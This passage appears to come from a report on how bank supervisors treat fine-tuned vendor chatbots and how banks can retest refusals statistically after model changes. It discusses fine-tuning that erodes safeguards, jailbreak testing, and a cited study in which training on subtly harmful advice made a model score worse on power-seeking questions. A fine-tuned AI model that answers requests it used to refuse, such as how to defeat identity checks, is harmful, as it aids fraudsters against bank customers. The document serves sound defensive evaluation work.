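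The most useful idea for a bank that fine-tunes a vendor's model is probably "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. In the running example, the team that tuned the chatbot tested only the quality of its service. Someone with no stake in the launch would be more likely to ask what else the training had changed. The agencies don't insist on a separate department for this, and they say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review.

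Effective challenge needs people with the right knowledge, though, and bank validators who are experts on default rates may know very little about refusals. The previous section described a researcher whose software missed refusals because they contained curly apostrophes. A validator who doesn't know such errors are possible can't effectively challenge a measured refusal rate.

Section VII of SR 26-2 covers vendor models. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but say that the principles still apply. They consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose. The bank's own staff or outsiders can do the validation. If a bank customises the model, sound practice also includes "documenting, justifying, and evaluating adjustments" as part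 of validation.

Under SR 11-7, supervisors already expected banks to document and justify their customisation choices. The word "evaluating" is new, and it is the most important of the three for fine-tuning. A bank that adjusts a traditional vendor scorecard may change a dozen coefficients and can give a reason for each. A LoRA adapter can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers for a single table of weights, and nobody chose any of them individually. The bank can document its training data and settings, and justify wanting a chatbot that can answer questions about its products, but neither step would reveal that the tuned model refuses fewer requests. The bank could detect that only by evaluating the tuned model against the original on something other than customer service.

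In other respects, Section VII is weaker than what it replaced. The agencies no longer tell banks to require test results from vendors or to make a contingency plan for losing the product. A bank that wants its vendor's safety results therefore can't cite a requirement for them in the guidance.

### Why SR 26-2 barely reaches a fine-tuned chatbot

Footnote 3 of the US supervisory guidance SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce answers) on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If Section VII did apply to fine-tuned language models, the bank would evaluate its own adjustments, which would reasonably answer much of the question of who should check for lost safeguards.

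The agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls it applies to such systems, as with anything else outside the guidance. They don't specify a method for choosing those controls or a minimum standard for them.

The exclusion is strange because it treats tools that do related work differently. SR 26-2 covers a statistical model that scores loan applications, and a large bank that customised a vendor's version would evaluate the changes. The guidance doesn't cover the credit-risk assistant that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned, because it writes its recommendations in sentences, even though it gave heavily biased answers. A bank could probably bring some fine-tuned language models within the guidance by having them output only a number, such as the probability that a message is fraudulent. The agencies haven't explained how they would treat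 a generative model used this way.

The reasons for the exclusion are reasons to avoid detailed instructions, and Section VII contains no detailed instructions. Much of traditional validation assumes that a model makes predictions which later come true or don't, so a supervisor who required it for chatbots might get a lot of paperwork and little safety. The technology also changes quickly enough that detailed instructions would soon be out of date. But a bank can document, justify and evaluate a fine-tuning job about as easily as a change to a scorecard, and the evaluation might take an afternoon.

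Even if the agencies deleted footnote 3, a bank would have a respectable argument for keeping its chatbot out of model risk management. The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". The bank uses a chatbot for the text it writes in reply to a question. One could argue that the chatbot also produces estimates, since it calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one, but the bank doesn't use those probabilities.

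The definition of model risk also suits safeguards poorly. The agencies define it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences generally, including damage to a bank's reputation. If a fraudster uses one bank's chatbot to learn how identity checks work, then robs a customer of a different bank, the first bank loses nothing, so hardly any of the harm counts as model risk under the new definition. If the victim is the first bank's own customer and the bank refunds the money, the same chatbot answer has a financial consequence. Safeguards exist largely to protect outsiders, so a definition that counts only financial consequences will tend to undervalue them.

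Finally, SR 26-2 is not enforceable on its own, even for the models it covers. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they say they may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". That exception is narrower than it would once have been, because in August 2026 two of the three agencies, the OCC and FDIC, adopted a final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), that defines "unsafe or unsound practices" narrowly.

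According to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026), an OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on November 2, 2026 limits what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule also limits Matters Requiring Attention, the formal findings that a bank has to correct. Examiners can issue one before harm is likely, but only if they reasonably expect material financial harm or find an actual violation of law. For anything less, they can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank has no duty to act on. The rule doesn't bind the Federal Reserve, which has adopted a similar focus without a formal rule.

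When it announced the rule, the OCC (2026) said examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Examiners would usually encounter lost refusals as one of these lower-priority concerns, such as a missing test or a validation report that doesn't mention safety. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the rule's new limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

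### What fills the gap

With SR 26-2 set aside, the most important remaining principle is that a bank can't hand its responsibilities to a supplier. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC stated in their June 2023 joint guidance on third parties that using one "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance is non-binding, but the underlying duty comes from statute.

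If a third party won't share information, the agencies say the bank should identify and document what is missing, understand the risk this creates and consider how to reduce it. The bank might obtain other information, add controls or monitoring, or use a different supplier. A bank whose vendor won't explain how it trained the model's refusals could test the refusals directly, and the results would be better evidence about its own chatbot than the vendor's explanation. The agencies offer similar advice to a bank with too little bargaining power to get the contract terms it wants, which is common among customers of large AI companies.

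The principle also makes sense as policy, because the bank chose the vendor, decided to offer the chatbot to customers and can switch it off. If supervisors excused banks whose vendors withheld information, banks would have a reason to buy from vendors that disclose nothing. The drawback is that the bank may be answerable for faults it can do little about, such as a foundation model that never refused unfair lending requests even before the bank altered it, though the agencies' position is that the bank can choose not to buy such a model.

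The third-party guidance leaves a gap, though, when a bank fine-tunes a vendor's model. The agencies wrote it to help banks manage what suppliers do, through planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. In the running example, the supplier did nothing wrong after delivery. The bank's own training reduced the refusals, so the loss is an internal matter. A bank could do excellent due diligence on the vendor, receive everything it asked for, and still not find out that its own version was worse. Section VII of SR 26-2 covers the bank's changes, but it doesn't apply.

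A bank that downloads Meta's Llama for free might have a third-party relationship with Meta under the 2023 guidance, which covers any business arrangement "by contract or otherwise". The agencies note that such a relationship can exist without a contract or payment. But Meta may not know that the bank exists, so the bank has nobody to negotiate with or monitor. It would have to treat nearly everything about Meta's safety training as missing information and make up for it with its own tests.

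If the bank tunes Llama on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft is clearly a third party, and Meta resembles a subcontractor. Commenters on a draft of the 2023 guidance complained that banks have no leverage over subcontractors, so the agencies focused the final version on how the third party manages its own suppliers. Under that approach, the bank would ask Microsoft what it knows about Meta's safeguards and whether it tests them after tuning.

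In September 2026, the agencies and the National Credit Union Administration also proposed a shorter, less prescriptive replacement for this guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) concludes that banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when performing regulated banking activities. But the proposal drops the lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. It reserves the most attention for relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. A chatbot that has lost some of its refusals isn't disrupted in the ordinary sense, and may be working better than before by the measures the bank tracks. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment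 Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies are accepting comments until December 16, 2026.

The closest thing to federal guidance on a fine-tuned chatbot is a framework that the OCC wrote for its examiners rather than for banks. The OCC published it on November 4, 2026, and announced it in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Despite the title, the framework covers ordinary customer-service chatbots. Following an executive order of September 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise" and "potential". The OCC notes that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 still covers other AI models.

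The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk, performance monitoring and extensions of model risk management. The OCC doesn't want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure or misuse grow. It also suggests that a bank can classify a system by those consequences, how much power the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. A simple program allowed to start payments might need stricter controls than an advanced model that drafts internal documents.

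For a fine-tuned model this is a better starting point than materiality under SR 26-2, because the OCC mentions misuse and doesn't tie the classification to a portfolio. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, both before deployment and after a material change, and may reassess the system's risk when such changes occur. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Covering rare events is very important here because the chatbot's average answer improved after fine-tuning, and the problem lies in 20 additional answers to requests that few customers will ever make.

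The OCC's framework for examiners doesn't set expectations for banks, and nearly every suggestion in it is worded with "may" or "could". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It is still sensible for a bank to read the framework, because its examiner has read it. Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) reports that even before the framework appeared, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks detailed questions about AI governance, vendor risk and ways to shut systems down.

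In September 2026 the state supervisors' umbrella group published something similar, a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most US banks are small, so the guide could cover many below the $30 billion mark in SR 26-2. Those banks may also need it more, since a small bank is less likely to employ anyone who has tested a language model.

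Other laws apply whatever the bank supervisors do. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, points out that a generative system for loan decisions remains subject to fair-lending law and to the rules on telling applicants about adverse decisions. It argues that banks have lost "one frame to defend the model under". That description fits lending, because the credit-risk assistant's biased answers could break the law and a bank would have to deal with them with or without SR 26-2. But fair-lending law has little bearing on a chatbot that explains how to get past an identity check. The other laws on FINOS's list leave much more of the gap open when a model loses its general refusals.

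Observers disagree about whether the gap needs filling. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have the tools to check that these systems operate safely, even though the agencies stopped short of making rules. A group of state attorneys general wants Congress to step in. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with the federal agencies', which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. Harker is probably right that examiners can ask good questions, but OCC and FDIC examiners have had less power since November to insist that banks answer them adequately.

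In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", particularly on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They don't appear to have published it by early December 2026. Such a request would only gather views, so any new guidance would probably follow it by many months.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks for financial soundness, issued its model risk principles in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23, and they took effect in May 2024. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027.

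| | US: SR 26-2 | Britain: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since April 2026 | Since May 2024 | From May 2027 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Output of a "model" | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | Results of any kind, including those of AI methods |
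| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Vendor models | Bank validates them and evaluates its own adjustments | Bank applies the same standards as to its own models | Bank applies its own model risk framework |
| Changes to a model | Affect the timing and extent of validation | Material changes need independent validation | Can prompt a new review |
| Harm that counts as model risk | Financial | Financial, legal and reputational | Financial, operational and reputational |

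The most important difference is in the row on outputs. The PRA adopted most of the 2011 US definition of a model but allowed the output to be qualitative. A paragraph of text is a qualitative output, so a chatbot can count as a model under the PRA's definition but not under the US one. The Canadian definition can also cover a chatbot because it explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Neither supervisor needed special rules for generative AI to do this, which weakens the argument that the technology is too new for general principles.

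The PRA expects a bank that uses a vendor's model to satisfy itself that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, to check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit its business, and to validate its own use of the model. This is tougher than Section VII in one respect, because the bank has to judge the vendor's testing as well as its own. It may also be unrealistic for a foundation model, because a bank can't easily hold a vendor's safety training to its own standards if it has never had any for safety training. The bank would probably rely on its own tests of the model, as a US bank would.

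SS1/23 also requires a bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework, so the PRA knows whom to question about it. This requirement doesn't specify how to test a chatbot.

The British and Canadian rules also have limits. SS1/23 applies in full only to banks with permission to use internal models for capital, so it doesn't fully cover many smaller British banks. Both supervisors also let banks scale their effort to a model's risk, and a British or Canadian bank could underrate the risk of a customer-service chatbot for much the same reasons as an American one. A wider definition of harm makes that mistake less likely, because newspaper coverage of a chatbot coaching fraudsters would damage the bank's reputation even if it lost no money.

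Singapore may go further. In November 2025 its central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They would explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents, and would also apply to AI obtained from third parties.

### The running example under US and British supervision

Suppose the bank with the fine-tuned chatbot is a US national bank with $80 billion in assets. The chatbot's refusal rate has fallen from 97% to 93%, and nobody at the bank knows.

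SR 26-2 is written for banks of this size, but it doesn't cover the chatbot. If the bank had followed Section VII voluntarily, it would have documented the 20,000 customer-service records and the training settings, justified the project by the need for accurate answers, and then evaluated the result. The evaluation would have revealed the weakened safeguards only if someone had thought to test refusals. Effective challenge is supposed to produce that kind of suggestion. SR 26-2 doesn't specify how large a drop in refusals should send the model back for validation.

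Under the 2023 third-party guidance, the bank would have asked the vendor about its safeguards and recorded what it couldn't find out. A careful bank might have learned from this that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but a less careful one would just have filed the vendor's answers, which accurately described the model as it was before the bank fine-tuned it.

Then an OCC examiner visits. Using the new framework, the examiner might ask what the bank doesn't want the chatbot to do, whether it reconsidered this after fine-tuning, and how it watches for rare but harmful answers. The bank has no good answer to the second and third questions. But suppose the only known harm is that a fraudster used the chatbot's advice to take $40,000 from a customer's account. That is 0.00005% of the bank's assets, too little to materially harm its financial condition, and one theft is poor evidence that such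 harm is coming. Unless the bank also broke a law, perhaps in how it handled the customer's claim, the examiner could probably do no more than make a supervisory observation, and the bank could choose to change nothing.

If the same bank were British and had permission to use its own capital models, SS1/23 would apply. The bank would list the chatbot among its models, assign it a risk tier and have independent validators review it before launch. It would also need to assess the vendor's testing. If the vendor hosted the model and supplied only a verdict of "deployable", that would be weak evidence, and the validators could recommend restricting the chatbot's use until they had better evidence. Fine-tuning a model on 10 million tokens and letting the public use it would probably count as a material change.

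The validators might still miss that the chatbot now answers requests it used to refuse. The PRA's principles don't mention refusals, and a team that tested only accuracy and politeness could produce a report that looked thorough. But the bank would have had to state the chatbot's limitations in writing, and a supervisor can notice that a report has no section on misuse. The PRA could then press the responsible senior manager to have the model validated again, probably without first having to show that the lapse threatened the bank's finances.

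In both countries the supervisor would normally question the bank. US agencies have some power to examine companies that provide services to banks. Several commenters on the draft third-party guidance urged them to use it on providers that much of the industry depends on, but the agencies didn't revise the guidance on that point. The vendor would therefore probably learn of the examiner's questions from the bank, and the contract would determine whether it had to help answer them.

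## When should a change trigger revalidation, and what should be tested?

A bank should retest a chatbot's refusals after any change that could alter its answers, and repeat the full validation when the old evidence no longer applies to the model or its purpose. To test refusals, the bank gives the same few hundred harmful prompts to the provider's original model and the changed one, then compares the answers.

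US supervisors have not set revalidation triggers for generative AI, so a bank has to define its own. Even for the models that SR 26-2 covers, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say only that the timing of validation varies with factors such as the "frequency and scope of model changes".

### Which changes should count

In the table below, full validation means repeating the review of the design, training data, quality of service and safeguards. A targeted safety test covers only harmful requests and the harmless ones that resemble them. A log entry records what changed, when, and who approved it.

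| Who | Change | Earlier evidence that still holds | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | First fine-tuning, or a new kind of training data | Tests of the provider's original model | Full validation |
| Bank | Fresh data of the same kind, or a new adapter trained on it | Tests of the original model, and the design review | Targeted safety test, plus the usual service tests |
| Bank | Compression to make the model cheaper to run | Review of the training data and purpose | Targeted safety and service tests |
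| Bank | New use for the same model | Results on general harmful prompts | Full validation, with prompts written for the new use |
| Bank | Filter removed or loosened | Tests of the model without filters | Targeted test of the whole chatbot |
| Bank | New standing instructions, temperature or reasoning setting | Review of the training data, but few test results | Targeted safety test |
| Bank | Filter added or tightened | Safety results, as a cautious estimate | Log entry, plus a check that ordinary requests get through |
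| Provider | New base version | The bank's prompts and standards, but no test results | Full validation |
| Provider | Retirement of a model | Everything, until the shutdown date | Log entry now, full validation of the replacement |
| Provider | Altered filters | Tests of the model without filters, if the bank has any | Targeted test of the whole chatbot |
| Provider | Altered safety check after tuning | The bank's own test results | Log entry, because old and new verdicts aren't comparable |

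Even a small fine-tuning job should trigger revalidation. Guo and colleagues severely weakened one model's refusals by fine-tuning it on only 100 harmless examples. A trigger based on computing power, like the EU's threshold for treating a modifier as a provider, would miss a job that small.

A bank should test a model again after compressing it, because compression often changes every weight slightly, for instance by storing each number with fewer digits. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the old one, so the bank should treat the result as a new model and validate it fully.

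Harmless-looking changes to the chatbot's instructions can have large effects. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a Google model 50 times to name the best album ever, and it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time. Adding a statement that the user disliked the album cut that share to zero, while adding a statement that the album was overrated cut it only to 74%. The effect of telling a bank's chatbot to avoid a subject may depend just as much on the wording.

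Before a provider retires a model, the bank should run its tests on that model and save the answers. The bank can't rerun the old model after the shutdown, so it will have to rely on the records it kept to settle any disagreement about whether the replacement is worse.

Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, and a bank that waits for a notice would miss such a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

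### Changes, results and the calendar

A trigger based on change lets the bank test a new version before customers see it. It fails when nobody tells the bank about the change, or when new risks appear while the model stays the same, such as when fraudsters invent a scam that none of the test prompts cover.

Triggers based on measured results can catch both, and banks already use them for traditional models. SR 26-2 describes persistent deviations outside a bank's performance thresholds as a reason to adjust or redevelop a model. But live monitoring works badly for refusals, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose the bank's chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a month and ten of them include a harmful request. If fine-tuning raises the share of these requests the chatbot answers from 3% to 7%, harmful answers rise from about one to about two every three months. Detecting that increase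 from the logs would take years. The bank therefore has to get its measurements mostly by repeating the test, although a single serious answer in the logs should also trigger a retest.

According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the US agencies dropped the annual review requirement in April, though banks may choose to keep annual reviews for their most material models. A calendar trigger is crude, but it is still worth having for a hosted chatbot because it is the only one of the three triggers that reliably catches unannounced updates. Rerunning the safety test monthly seems reasonable. If the bank runs downloaded weights on its own servers, nobody can change them remotely, so it could rerun the test once or twice a year, mainly to add prompts about new kinds of fraud.

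### What to compare with what

The bank should test the provider's original model as the baseline, using the same prompts, instructions, filters, temperature and scoring as for the fine-tuned model. The provider's published refusal rate is not a suitable baseline, because the provider probably used different prompts and a different scorer.

Comparing each version only with the one before it is also a mistake. If the bank retrains every quarter and the model's refusal rate falls 1.5 points each time, the model might pass every comparison and still lose six points in a year. An additional comparison with the previous version is useful for finding which retraining job lowered the rate.

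Kaplan mostly used another baseline, a copy of the model fine-tuned on correct advice. This suits research on what harmful training data does, because comparing against that copy removes the effect of fine-tuning itself. But a bank with harmless data needs its test to detect that effect.

A model's settings can affect whether the harm from fine-tuning shows up in tests. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before answering, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the tuned model behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often on questions about whether it would seek power or resources for itself. A bank's data wouldn't be deliberately harmful, so its gap may be much smaller. But firms shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money,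 and a bank that might do so should test with reasoning on and off.

The bank needs to know how the chatbot behaves at the temperature setting customers will get. Setting the temperature to zero would make the answers vary less, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against adjusting temperature for that purpose.

### Prompts for a bank's own risks

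A general safety test covers topics such as malware, weapons and hate. A bank should run one, but it can miss harms specific to banking, as Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant showed. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that public benchmarks are sampling instruments and may not reflect an institution's products, rules or appetite for risk.

The bank's fraud investigators are probably best placed to write the missing prompts, because they know how callers try to get past identity checks, recruit people to move stolen money, or split deposits to avoid reports. Each harmful prompt should be paired with a similar harmless one, such as a customer asking how to regain access to a locked account, because some repairs make a model refuse ordinary requests. It would also help to withhold some prompts from the fine-tuning team, so that nobody trains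 the model to pass the test.

Test reports should give a separate score for each category. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that the average score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although the score for one of them had fallen by about 18 points. If only ten of 500 prompts covered account takeovers, a model could stop refusing those requests entirely and the overall average would barely change.

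### Is the drop real?

In the running example, the original model refused 485 of 500 prompts and the tuned one refused 465. The drop is four percentage points, but a different set of 500 prompts would have given a somewhat different figure. If one treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the drop) is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 500 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 500) = 0.0137, or 1.37 points.

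The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.3 to 6.7 points. It excludes zero, so the drop is probably real. With 100 prompts and the same percentages, the interval would run from −2 to 10 points, and the bank couldn't rule out that nothing had changed.

The samples aren't independent, though, because both models answered the same prompts. The better method looks at what happened to each prompt. Suppose the results were:

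| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 457 | 28 |
| **Original answers** | 8 | 7 |

The 464 prompts on which the models agree say nothing about which is safer. McNemar's test uses only the other 36. If fine-tuning had made no difference, about 18 refusals would have disappeared and about 18 would have appeared. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses an exact calculation when fewer than 25 prompts changed and an approximation above that. Here the approximation gives

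(28 − 8 − 1)² / 36 = 10.0,

and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than twice in 1,000 tests.

For the size of the drop, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study of fine-tuning across languages, uses a paired standard error. With *b* refusals lost, *c* gained and *n* prompts, it is

√((*b* + *c*) − (*c* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(36 − 0.8) / 500 = 0.0119.

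That narrows the interval modestly, to between 1.7 and 6.3 points. Pairing would help more if fewer answers had changed in both directions. Even with pairing, a very small test can be inconclusive. With 100 prompts, six refusals lost and two gained, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time, according to the exact test.

The paired table also helps divide responsibility. The tuned model refused 20 fewer harmful requests overall, but it answered 28 that the vendor's model had refused. The other seven of its 35 harmful answers were to prompts that the vendor's model had also answered. The outcome of a dispute over a particular answer could depend on which group it belongs to.

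That attribution is inexact because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, in which the tester runs an unchanged model twice and compares the answers. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about three points. If the bank's original model changed its answer on 30 prompts between two runs, the bank should hesitate to blame fine-tuning for any one of the 28.

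Repeated runs also reveal harmful answers that a single run can miss. If a model answers a harmful prompt one time in ten, a single run will usually produce a refusal, but a fraudster who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

### How many prompts are enough?

Kaplan calculates the smallest drop that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or about 3.3 points for the bank's 500 prompts. Detecting a two-point drop would take roughly 1,400 prompts if answers changed at the same rate, since halving the detectable drop requires four times as many prompts.

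Many safety tests are much smaller. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could detect only drops of 11 to 23 points or more. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, but that drop was within the noise. A bank could truthfully report "no significant change" from such a test and would still know little about whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards.

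A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures, especially when the test is small. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). With no failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be nearly 1%. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, points out that with no failures in 12 trials, it could still be about 22%.

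The trials have to be independent, and reworded versions of the same question aren't independent. If the 300 prompts were 50 questions with six wordings each, a cautious bank would count 50 trials, and the limit would be nearly 6%.

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses none of 24 unfair-lending prompts, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the bank knew the rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which here would run from 0% to about 14%. A bank will most often need these methods for small sets of specialist prompts.

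### Setting the limits

The bank should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. It should limit how far safety performance can drop from the original model, because a large drop shows that fine-tuning did damage. It should also limit the tuned model's total failure rate, in case the original already failed too often. For a few categories, such as instructions for taking over an account, one confirmed harmful answer should be enough to stop the release.

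A bank should require evidence that any drop is small before it passes a model. Finding no significant drop isn't enough, because a test with very few prompts can easily miss a real one. Suppose the bank will accept a drop of up to two points, and requires the whole 90% interval to lie below that. In the 500-prompt test the interval runs from about 2.0 to 6.0 points, so the tuned chatbot fails. In the 100-prompt version it runs from −0.6 to 8.6, and the chatbot fails again because the bank hasn't ruled out a drop of more than two points. To have an 80% chance of passing a model that hadn't changed at all, the bank would need about 1,100 prompts. The two-point limit is only an illustration, and a bank whose chatbot can move money should probably set a lower one.

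Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, take a similar approach to absolute limits. They start from the assumption that a model's failure rate is too high and certify it only if the data reject that. They also allow for mistakes by the AI model that scores the answers, which they call the judge. People label a small sample of answers to measure the share of harmful ones the judge catches (TPR) and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags (FPR). If the bank will tolerate a true failure rate of *α*, the judge should flag, at that limit,

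FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *α*

of all answers.

Suppose *α* is 5% and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The formula gives a passing mark of 6.4%. Allowing for chance in both the 500-prompt test and a human-labelled sample of 100 harmful and 400 harmless answers lowers the mark to about 4.3%, or at most 21 flagged answers. The tuned chatbot would fail easily. The original model, with a true failure rate of 3%, would narrowly fail too, because the judge would flag about 23 of its answers. With 2,000 prompts, the mark rises to about 5.0% and the original would probably pass. Under this rule, a bank that tests too little mostly rejects good models, which is much better than approving bad ones.

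A consistent judge's mistakes largely cancel out when the bank compares two versions of the model, as Kaplan argues. But the mistakes may not cancel out if fine-tuning changed how the model phrases its refusals, so someone should read a sample of answers from both versions.

### Sign-off and rollback

Someone independent of the fine-tuning team should decide whether to approve the change after reading both the summary figures and the 28 newly harmful answers. Payzun and colleagues suggest three possible decisions: approval, conditional approval or rejection. If 25 of the 28 answers were tasteless jokes and three explained how to defeat the identity check, a reviewer might approve the change on condition that the team adds a filter for identity questions and retests the whole chatbot with the filter on. A conditional approval should expire on a fixed date, because otherwise the conditions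 tend to become permanent.

Banks are starting to consider AI agents for validation work. Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that such an agent should never be allowed to waive a required test or approve a model. That seems right, particularly since an agent built on the same foundation model as the chatbot might share its blind spots.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when something goes wrong. The bank should keep the old adapter, base model, instructions and filter settings together, because restoring only one of them can create an untested combination. Detaching a LoRA adapter is the quickest rollback, but the bank loses the service improvements the adapter provided. If a hosted provider has retired the old base model, the bank may be unable to roll back. The person on duty should be able to switch versions after one serious harmful answer without waiting for a committee's approval.

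Payzun and colleagues also recommend shadow mode, in which the new version processes real requests without customers seeing its answers, and canary releases, which give it to a small share of customers first. Both are good ways to find service problems and needless refusals, but like live monitoring, they are poor at finding lost safeguards because harmful requests are rare. A canary release to 5% of the chatbot's customers would receive one about once every two months.

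### What people in banking have proposed

The published proposals all call for new tests after a change, but only some would have caught the problem in the running example.

In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues extend the old SR 11-7 framework to language models. They work at Wells Fargo but write in their own name. They would test a model's implementation after any change to the model, its data source or its environment, and monitor it against set thresholds with a plan for poor results. Under these rules, the tuned chatbot would have been retested. The tests might still have missed the lost refusals, because the toxicity check looks for language that breaches decorum, and a chatbot can explain politely how to defeat an identity check. They also call for extensive jailbreak tests, but mainly when discussing leaks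 of confidential information.

Payzun and colleagues at Prometeia, an Italian firm that advises banks, would treat a new foundation model, prompt template or guardrail as a controlled change and rerun accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios. They warn that a newer model may score better on benchmarks but have different refusal behavior. They leave acceptance criteria to each institution, so a bank could follow their advice by testing only 50 prompts and find no problems.

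Garcia-Lorite, of the Spanish bank BBVA, and Merino, of the insurer VidaCaixa, measure change more precisely. They run each prompt many times under fixed settings, store the distribution of responses as a baseline, and measure how far later distributions move from it. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works for hosted models. It also gives a simple measure of how much a filter helps. If the tuned chatbot answers 7% of harmful prompts without a filter and 2% with it, the filter removes 71% of the failures. They acknowledge that repeated runs are expensive and can still miss rare responses.

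Their experiments also show how much results depend on the scoring rule. They asked a model to classify a medium-risk borrower, and it sometimes began with "High risk" and then corrected its answer. Under one wording of the prompt, the model was right every time when the whole answer was scored, but not when only the first line was. If a chatbot refuses in its first sentence and helps in its third, scoring only the first line would have the opposite effect and make the model look safer than it is.

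None of these proposals comes with evidence that it has detected a lost safeguard in a working bank. They are still sensible designs from people who know the field, and a bank could combine the change list from Payzun and colleagues with repeated runs of its most dangerous prompts.

### The cost of testing every change

Full validation may take several people weeks, so a bank that adjusts its chatbots every week might not be able to do it for each adjustment. For this reason, most changes in the table require less than full validation.

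It is much weaker against the targeted test. Running 500 prompts three times on both versions produces 3,000 answers, or 1.5 million tokens at 500 tokens each, compared with the 10 million the bank used for training. The original model's answers can be reused until the provider or the settings change. People would mainly need to read the answers that changed, and reading 36 answers at five minutes each takes three hours.

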